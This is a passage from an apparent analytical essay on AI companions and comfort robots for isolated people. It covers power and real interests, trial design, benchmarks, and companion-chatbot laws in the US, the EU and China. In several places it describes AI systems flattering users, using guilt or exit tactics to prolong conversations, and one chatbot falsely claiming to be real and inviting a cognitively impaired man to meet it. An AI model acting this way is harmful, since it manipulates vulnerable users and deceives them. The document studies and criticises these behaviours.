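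On Lukes's view, a care home resident who doesn't complain hasn't necessarily consented to her care. If she has never seen a well-staffed home, she may not think to ask for one. But her silence doesn't prove that she has been manipulated, so someone has to establish her real interests. Lukes leaves this to the resident herself, whose real interests are what she would choose if she were reasonably independent of the people who have power over her, for instance through democratic participation.

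Critics replied that this only appears to leave the choice to her. Ted Benton pointed out that an observer still has to decide which conditions make her independent enough, and then guess what she would choose under them. The observer also has to know that no other influence has replaced the one removed. If her whole upbringing would have had to be different, it is doubtful that the imagined chooser is the same person. Colin Hay found the approach condescending because it treats ordinary people as dupes and assumes that an academic can see their true interests when they cannot.

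In the second edition, Lukes gave up the idea of a single, final list of real interests. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, and that the researcher has to justify the choice. He kept the more modest claim that powerful people and institutions can mislead others through censorship, through disinformation, or by making an arrangement look natural when it could be changed. He added that such power is only ever partly effective, and that people who are not misled about an arrangement can still have good reason to go along with it.

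In *Three-Dimensional Power*, Dowding (2006) offers Lukes some support by denying that people have privileged access to their own reasons for acting. This is plausible, but knowing someone's reasons is different from knowing what is good for her. Ruth's daughter might be right that her mother stays in because she is afraid of falling, and still be wrong that the choir would make her mother's life better.

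People who seem content may also simply be keeping their complaints to themselves. Lukes notes that the Calcutta widows who seldom described their health as poor may have changed what they said rather than what they wanted, because their society expected women not to complain. A resident who depends on her carers has a similar reason to tell them that everything is fine. Asking her in private, and telling her what other homes provide, would give a better idea of what she wants without anyone claiming to know it for her.

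Asking people for their views can itself become a way of calming them. In *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance*, Edelman (1975) argued that describing a low-status group's dealings with authorities as joint participation encourages quiescence, whereas describing them as conflict does not. A residents' panel offers only reassurance unless its decisions can change something.

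### When comfort suits each person but harms the group

Comfort can harm people collectively even if nobody is wrong about their own interests. Suppose a care home with 100 residents has cut its evening staff. An inspector will investigate if at least five residents complain, and an investigation will lead the home to restore the staff. Each resident has a 10 per cent chance of complaining, independently of the others. The home then gives each resident a robot that makes the evenings more pleasant and complaints less likely. The robot is worth 20 points to each resident, and restoring the staff would be worth 100.

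| | Chance that each resident complains | Chance of an investigation | Average value to each resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 10% | 98% | 98 |
| Robots, complaints halved | 5% | 56% | 76 |
| Robots, complaints down by four-fifths | 2% | 5% | 25 |

With these invented numbers, the robots leave everyone worse off on average. Yet each resident has good reason to accept one, even if she understands this. If the other 99 each still have a 10 per cent chance of complaining, a resident who keeps quiet instead of complaining lowers the chance of an investigation by only about 1.7 percentage points. She loses about 1.7 points on average but gains 20 from the robot.

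Asking what a person would choose if she understood the technology therefore misses this harm, because each resident's silence mostly hurts the others. Real complaints are not independent, since one can encourage another, and an inspector might act on a single serious report. The robots might also have no effect on complaints, in which case each resident would gain 20 points.

### Loneliness as a private problem

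In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companies sell AI companions to fill the gap left by declining public investment in mental health services, community facilities and welfare. The companies present loneliness as a lack of something the user can buy, which draws attention away from its social causes. Muldoon and Parke call this depoliticising loneliness. A companion may give people just enough comfort to cope while their circumstances stay the same.

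The name "cruel companionship" adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's phrase "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but stands in the way of one. Edelman had described a similar shift from public causes to private failings in welfare offices, where some social workers withheld destitute people's cheques unless they accepted counselling on how to spend money and raise children. The social workers saw this as help, but it suggested that poor people's main problem was personal inadequacy rather than a shortage of money. Similarly, a companion treats Ruth's problem as loneliness, when part of it is that the evening bus no longer runs.

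Muldoon and Parke's article is theoretical and contains no new data from users. Muldoon and Parke accept that these dynamics do not affect everyone, and they don't test whether people with companions become less likely to campaign for a bus, support spending on care or join a local group. The French trial of personal conversations with AI measured time with friends and family but not political activity. Some loneliness also has no public remedy, and restoring the bus would not bring back Ruth's husband or her closest friends.

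Replika's users protested when they lost erotic role-play, which counts against any suggestion that companions make people passive in general. However, they demanded the return of the product, which fits Muldoon and Parke's claim that people now look to the market for a remedy.

### Robots in public elder care

Governments also buy robots to comfort isolated people. In *Feeling sad?*, a sociologist writing for the Spanish research centre CENIE calls a robot for a lonely person a shiny patch on a social problem. In her view, a society that offers one is in effect admitting that it no longer knows how, or no longer wants, to maintain the communities and public services that keep people company. She objects to technology that replaces people, but not to technology that supports carers or helps people meet. The Sparrows raise a more specific version of this worry when they predict that managers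 would use robots to cut staff.

In 2022, for example, New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, to more than 800 older people. ElliQ starts conversations, suggests activities and gives health reminders. The following year the agency reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users and said they used the robot many times a day. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the reduction ElliQ caused.

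The agency presented ElliQ as an addition to human support, but the results it publicised covered loneliness and how much people used the robot, not home visits, caseworkers' hours or waiting lists. The results therefore do not show whether human services grew or shrank. A state could report the same fall in loneliness whether it added robots to a growing service or used them to make a shrinking one more bearable.

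Comparing a robot only with having no company can make a political choice look unavoidable. Lukes discusses steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who had to choose between clean air and their jobs, because strict pollution rules in one town might drive the work elsewhere. He argues that their real interest was in having both, which would have required national rules. Similarly, an older person who prefers a robot to an empty room may still prefer a visitor to the robot.

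Replacing carers with robots would also remove witnesses to poor care. A carer who finds that nobody has answered a resident's bell can tell the family, report the home or go on strike over staffing. A robot could send an alert, but the home or the manufacturer would decide who receives it.

### Automated empathy and complaints

There is very little direct evidence that expressions of sympathy from a machine make people drop complaints, legal claims or campaigns. The closest evidence is a fall in service calls after employers installed dummy thermostats, but these offered workers a feeling of control rather than sympathy.

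Chatbots could also have the opposite effect. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict. An angry customer who consults her own assistant may therefore become more determined to complain, and may come away with a well-written letter to send. A chatbot run by the company she is angry with may instead steer her towards accepting an apology, so researchers can't infer the effect of one chatbot from the effect of the other.

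A fall in complaints would not show whether customers had lost anything. Suppose 100 people drop their complaints after talking to a sympathetic chatbot. If none of them would have won a refund, the chatbot has saved everyone some trouble. If all of them would have won £50 each, they have lost £5,000 in total. The company's complaint figures and satisfaction scores could be the same in both cases.

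### Relief now and reform later

The obvious reply to these critics is that people can have comfort and still demand change. Suppose a council has ended its home visits, and campaigners ask it to withhold a robot from an isolated woman because her distress helps their case. She might spend her last two winters lonelier than necessary for a reform that comes too late for her. This uses her suffering as a means to other people's ends, even if those ends are good. Nobody else is entitled to choose hardship for her, though she may choose it herself for a cause, as strikers do.

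The plan might not work anyway. Edelman observed that the most deprived people are often politically inactive, and that revolutions typically follow substantial improvements in the conditions of deprived classes. An exhausted, isolated person is poorly placed to organise anything, and a companion that helps her sleep might give her the energy to attend a meeting. Edelman's observation supports this only in part, because he meant improvements in people's actual conditions, not just in how they felt about them.

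A council with a fixed budget may still have to choose between robots and visitors, and officials may point to calmer residents as a reason not to restore the visits. These are objections to how the council spends its money and interprets the results, and they do not justify leaving the woman without comfort in the meantime. The council can give her the robot this week and keep her on the waiting list for a visitor, however contented she seems.

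## Testing whether comfort serves the user, and the rules that apply

A council that gives one isolated woman a robot this week will soon have to decide whether to buy five hundred more. Her smile can't settle that, and neither can the maker's satisfaction figures. Suppose the council is considering an AI companion for older people who live alone, as Ruth does. It could test whether the companion serves them by answering six questions in order:

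1. Which of their interests could the companion harm?
2. How can the council measure that interest separately from how much people like the product?
3. What would people be doing if they didn't have it?
4. What happens to them after they stop using it?
5. What did they do about the problem that was troubling them?
6. Do they still approve of the design once somebody has explained it?

### Working through the questions

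Ruth's main interest here is company from people she knows. For someone using a health chatbot, the main interest would be timely treatment, and for someone using an office thermostat, it would be working heating. The council should name the interest before it looks at any data, because an evaluator who starts from whatever the company already records will end up studying ratings and minutes of use.

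Each interest needs its own measure. Participants could keep a diary for one week in every eight, noting each visit, phone call and outing. For the thermostat, someone could count the days a broken heater goes unrepaired. The council should still ask people whether they like the companion, since comfort is worth something in itself. But it should report the answers separately, so that a high rating can't hide a fall in visits.

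The council could withdraw the companion for two months from a randomly chosen half of its users to see what happens when they stop using it. If Ruth starts ringing her friends again, the companion was probably taking their place. If she rings nobody and feels lonelier, it was probably filling time she would otherwise have spent alone. The first week is a poor time to measure this because she may just miss the companion. Users would have to agree to the withdrawal beforehand, and some will be too attached to agree.

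The fifth question is the hardest to answer with an ordinary trial. The trial has to measure whether people with a real problem acted on it, and most users don't have one. If one user in fifty does, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would include about 20 such people per group. The margin of error on the difference between the groups in the share who saw a doctor would then be roughly 30 percentage points. Researchers would do better to recruit people who already have a worrying symptom.

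To answer the last question, somebody outside the company should tell users how the companion replies to goodbyes, how the company makes money and what long-term studies have found. Some designs would stop working if users knew about them. *Monitor impact of affective AI in care on human-human relationships* reproduces 2019 recommendations from the engineering body IEEE that designers of intimate systems should not manipulate users psychologically unless the users know about it and have opted in. But IEEE also allows some opacity where a use such as emotional therapy requires it, provided that responsible parties can inspect the system. That exception could cover a good deal of benevolent deception, so it matters a lot who inspects the system.

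If users see less of their friends, know it, have decent alternatives and still prefer the companion, this isn't a harm to them under the working standard, though their friends may still have lost something.

### Compared with what?

In the loneliness studies, companions did well compared with YouTube videos and badly compared with a fellow student. Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion, argues that the effect of any chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Changing the comparison can change both the size of the effect and whether it is positive or negative. Medical researchers test new drugs against the existing treatment for the same reason.

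One of his examples is Therabot, a chatbot that experts tuned for mental health treatment. Over four weeks it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. But people may get worse when they know they are waiting for treatment, so Therabot's benefit might have looked smaller in a comparison with a human therapist, or even with people who were neither in treatment nor waiting for it. For somebody who faces months of waiting, though, the waiting list is the right comparison.

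The same thing happens with factual knowledge. People who asked ChatGPT about American crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the web.

The same companion can help or harm a user, depending on what it replaces. Suppose, as an invented example, that an hour with the companion raises Ruth's well-being by 2 points, an hour of television by 0 and an hour with a friend by 5. If the companion replaces television four times out of five and a friend the fifth time, she gains an average of 1 point an hour. If it replaces a friend half the time and television the other half, she loses half a point. She is worse off on average once more than 40 per cent of her hours with the companion would otherwise have gone to friends.

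The council therefore needs to know what the companion replaces, and Tappin warns that this is hard to find out. Browsing records leave out what people do offline, and people don't report their own habits reliably. The alternatives also change as more people adopt the technology; for example, the friend Ruth would have rung may be busy talking to her own bot.

Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a companion with two alternatives, no companion and a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is more demanding, because a jealous companion that discourages Ruth from seeing people could harm her even if she would be worse off without any companion. They don't count merely failing to benefit someone as harm, though the two are hard to tell apart when the comparison is with a better product. A council also has to compare the companion with whatever else the money would buy, such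 as a weekly visitor.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose the council randomly gives some people the companion and others a weekly phone call from a volunteer, and compares the two groups' loneliness a year later. Differences of about 0.2 standard deviations are small but worth knowing about. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

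Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect of that size (the trial's power) at 80 per cent. For d = 0.2, each group needs about 393 people who complete the final survey. The trial would have to recruit more than that to allow for dropouts. In the Stanford follow-up, only 37 per cent of the Character.AI users answered again after about a year.

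| Effect (d) | Needed at the end, per group | Recruited per group if 37% remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | about 170 |
| 0.2 | 393 | about 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | about 4,240 |

If the council recruited only 393 people per group and lost 63 per cent, about 145 would remain in each, and the trial would have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The council might then report that it had found no harm, even though the trial was too small to detect harm reliably.

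Recruiting more people doesn't correct for differences in who drops out. Suppose the companion has no effect and half the people in each group are content. In the phone-call group, 37 per cent of both contented and discontented people answer the final survey. In the companion group, 32 per cent of the contented and 42 per cent of the discontented answer. The response rate is 37 per cent in both groups, yet the council would find that 50 per cent of the phone-call group were content and only 43 per cent of the companion group. A larger trial would make this false result look more certain. The council would do better to spend some of the money on tracing people who don't reply.

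### What benchmarks can and cannot detect

A year-long trial is too slow for a developer who releases a new model every few months, so researchers have built quicker tests. In 2025 Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts based partly on what companion users write on Reddit. They judged whether each reply from a model encouraged companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. All the models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

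OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. On difficult test conversations, it scored an updated GPT-5 as behaving acceptably 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. It also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two such people, so a developer has to look for them deliberately.

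Tests in 2026, such as the psychiatric audit and SPINE, used longer conversations, so they detected a decline over many turns that a benchmark of single replies would have missed.

A test that grades a single conversation can miss unhealthy attachment that develops over many. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team studying how people come to depend on general-purpose chatbots. Many users move from practical tasks to emotional support within a few days, often without intending to. Hong Shen, one of the researchers, calls attachment "something that emerges over time". "I understand how you feel" may be harmless in the first week and part of an unhealthy attachment by the tenth, but the test would score it the same both times.

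The Carnegie Mellon team is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because ordinary conversations with chatbots are private. These cases can suggest how things go wrong but not how often, since only the worst outcomes reach a court. The team is also exploring simulated users who talk to a chatbot over a long period. Simulated users have no activities to give up and no relatives who might notice a change, so simulations can test whether a chatbot encourages attachment but not whether a person loses anything by it. A bad score is a good reason to delay a release, but most of the six questions remain unanswered even if a chatbot scores well.

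### The evidence for design changes

Limits on exit tactics have the most direct evidence of the common proposals, since people in the experiment with Jessie left sooner after a neutral goodbye. But nobody has shown that removing these tactics improves users' lives over a year.

Time limits could do more. In the earlier example, a hook that worked nine times in ten left Ruth 25 points worse off per session. If the app closed after an hour, she would be about 4.5 points better off on average. But the same limit would cut short someone else's worthwhile ninety-minute conversation. A break reminder is gentler, but users can dismiss it, and Ruth would never see one that appeared every three hours, because she talks for two.

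The evidence on whether it helps to refer people to other people is mixed. ChatGPT advised the Swiss patient to tell his doctor, and he didn't. ChatGPT Health's crisis message disappeared when researchers added irrelevant normal blood results, so a company can have a referral system that fails when a user needs it. A more specific offer, such as drafting a text to Ruth's daughter, might work better. A developer could test this by counting how many people send the drafted texts.

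Chatbots could also imitate people less. Luria (2025) argues in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that a companion can give emotional support without typing "hmm" or claiming to have felt the same way. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this some support, because people who used less relationship-seeking versions became less attached and found them just as helpful. But more people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version, so removing all warmth might do harm.

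### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Lawmakers favour a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, because it is cheap and easy to check. Such a notice should help people who are confused. Luria mentions a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. For someone like him, a rule against chatbots claiming to be real would be better still, since a user who sees a notice may still believe what the chatbot says.

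Most users are not confused, though, and Luria points out that they respond socially to a chatbot anyway. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies influenced readers whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or from a person. The notice therefore seems unlikely to protect people from flattery.

In 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and communication, argued that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may deepen the distress of isolated users. A man who has just described his wife's death may take the notice to mean that nobody is listening. Others confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person, so the reminder could encourage them to disclose more. Nobody has yet tested these predictions over months of use. For now, a notice at the start of a conversation seems a reasonable precaution, but repeating it in the middle of an emotional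 conversation has a plausible risk and little proven benefit.

### Companion laws in California and New York

California and New York each have one law on companion chatbots in force and a stricter one for minors that is not yet in force. California's current law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The governor signed the stricter one, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and its text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI.

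The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) sets out the notice that every operator must give, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* sets out the duty to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. On 28 October 2026, the governor signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors.

| | California, SB 243 (in force) | California, Adam's Law (main duties from July 2027) | New York, 2025 law (in force) | New York, minors' law (from January 2027) |
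|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Under-18s | Everyone | Under-18s |
| Notice that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Repeated during long sessions | At the start, at most daily, and every three hours | Bans suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | – | – |
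| Flattery | – | No excessive praise or flattery | – | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Leaving | – | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent return | – | No emotional appeals |
| Memory of earlier chats | – | Off by default | – | No personal details from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours old |
| Other people | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, and no discouraging a child from telling an adult or professional about health or safety concerns | Crisis referral | No encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help |

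The rules for minors cover most of the mechanisms that researchers have documented in AI companions. California also forbids a companion to encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or to ask the child to buy things to keep the relationship. New York's definition covers any generative AI with a conversational interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it seems to include ChatGPT and talking teddy bears as well as Character.AI.

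Adults get much less protection. Ruth would see a notice telling her something she already knows, and would get a crisis referral if she mentioned suicide. No provision in the table would stop her companion from flattering her or making her feel guilty for going to bed. The 63-year-old Swiss patient would have had no protection from a reassuring answer about his eyes. Adam's Law bars a companion from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device, but it is unclear whether saying "most such disturbances pass on their own" would count as a diagnosis.

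California bans praise that is disproportionate to the context, which still allows telling a child that she did well when she did. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without that qualification. It also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. This would stop a companion from probing for feelings to prolong a chat, but it might also stop a toy from asking a frightened five-year-old whether something had upset her at school.

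The limits on memory could have a similar side effect. If Daniel were 17, a chatbot would need to have stored yesterday's questions about the door handle to detect that he was repeating them. California exempts information necessary for a child's safety, but New York's text has no such exemption and specifically covers information about a user's health. The benefit of these limits is uncertain, because memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

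There may also be a gap in California's protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's extra duties towards users known to be minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but its own protections don't begin until 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, neither set of protections will apply in the first half of that year.

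Each state enforces its rules differently. In California, a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A contented fourteen-year-old who has gradually stopped seeing his friends would probably have no claim. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day under the 2025 law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and up to $25,000 per violation under the law for minors.

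Adam's Law comes closest to requiring a test of the product. Before releasing a new companion, operators must assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children and reduce any risk they find. Independent auditors will check whether they did from 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most specialist companion firms, are exempt from the audits until 2032. The auditors will examine policies, controls and the testing of safeguards, but they don't have to find out whether children who use the companion spend more or less time with other children.

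OpenAI supports the law, which it says combines strong protections with access to useful tools (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Lecher also reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute allows an operator to connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

### American consumer law

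General consumer protection law can cover adults whom the companion laws leave out. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Courts have not yet decided whether encouraging false comfort can count as deception when every user knows the product is a machine.

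In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders can reveal internal evidence that outside researchers lack, such as whether a company measured the effects of its goodbye messages. But they don't prohibit anything, and they focus on children and teenagers.

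### Europe and China

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to users of any age, prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is likely to cause, them significant harm. Tappin notes that a company can break the rule unintentionally, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global turnover.

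In principle, the rule covers a companion that uses guilt or false hints to keep people from leaving. A violation would be hard to prove, because a year of lost evenings results from many decisions to talk for another minute, none of which causes significant harm by itself. The rule also depends on what the person would "otherwise" have decided. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines to establish whether that means with no AI, with a different version of the same AI or with some other source of advice. A companion could comply under one of these comparisons and break the rule under another.

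Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The maximum fine, according to the law firm CMS, is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. A companion that flatters Ruth and pleads with her would still comply with this rule if it told her it was an AI.

A newer proposal fits companion apps better. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whoever runs them, whereas the existing ban covers only online platforms. It would also extend the definition of a vulnerable consumer to people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune, which might include a recent widow. The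 Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the proposal, and the act would not apply until a year after it came into force.

China's internet regulator dealt with emotional dependence more directly in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social contact or foster dependence. They would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. These provisions would cover adults as well as children. But a provider can displace users' friendships without making that a goal, for example by optimising only for ratings. The draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, which means monitoring some very private conversations.

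### Robots that do not talk

The American companion laws cover systems that converse, so they leave out Paro, a robot seal that only coos. A British principle fits Paro better. In 2010, the UK's engineering and arts research councils brought together experts, including Margaret Boden and Joanna Bryson, who wrote five principles for designers, sellers and users of robots. According to the fourth, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent.

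The group accepted that robot toys could give comfort and even a form of companionship. They worried that a manufacturer might persuade an attached owner or her family to spend more money by claiming that the robot had needs. The principle has no legal force, and its wording doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a care home lets a resident believe Paro is alive and so may be deceiving her without exploiting her.

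### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a more specific test for reliance. Claude may let a person rely on it in ways the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, so relying on Claude to write it is acceptable. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Under the constitution, Claude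 should also avoid flattering people and be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

The two approaches would often lead to the same reply, but they might differ on Daniel's fifth question about the door handle. A model that gave most weight to his clear instruction would answer him again, while one guided by what he would endorse on reflection would have more reason to point out that he was asking for reassurance. OpenAI could reply that he also values getting better, and that a good model should infer this. Anthropic's test has the same difficulty as Railton's theory, because Claude would have to guess what a more reflective Daniel would want.

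Publishing principles doesn't guarantee that models will follow them either. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Both documents also concern what a model does in conversation, so a company could follow its own document exactly without knowing whether Ruth had gone back to the choir.
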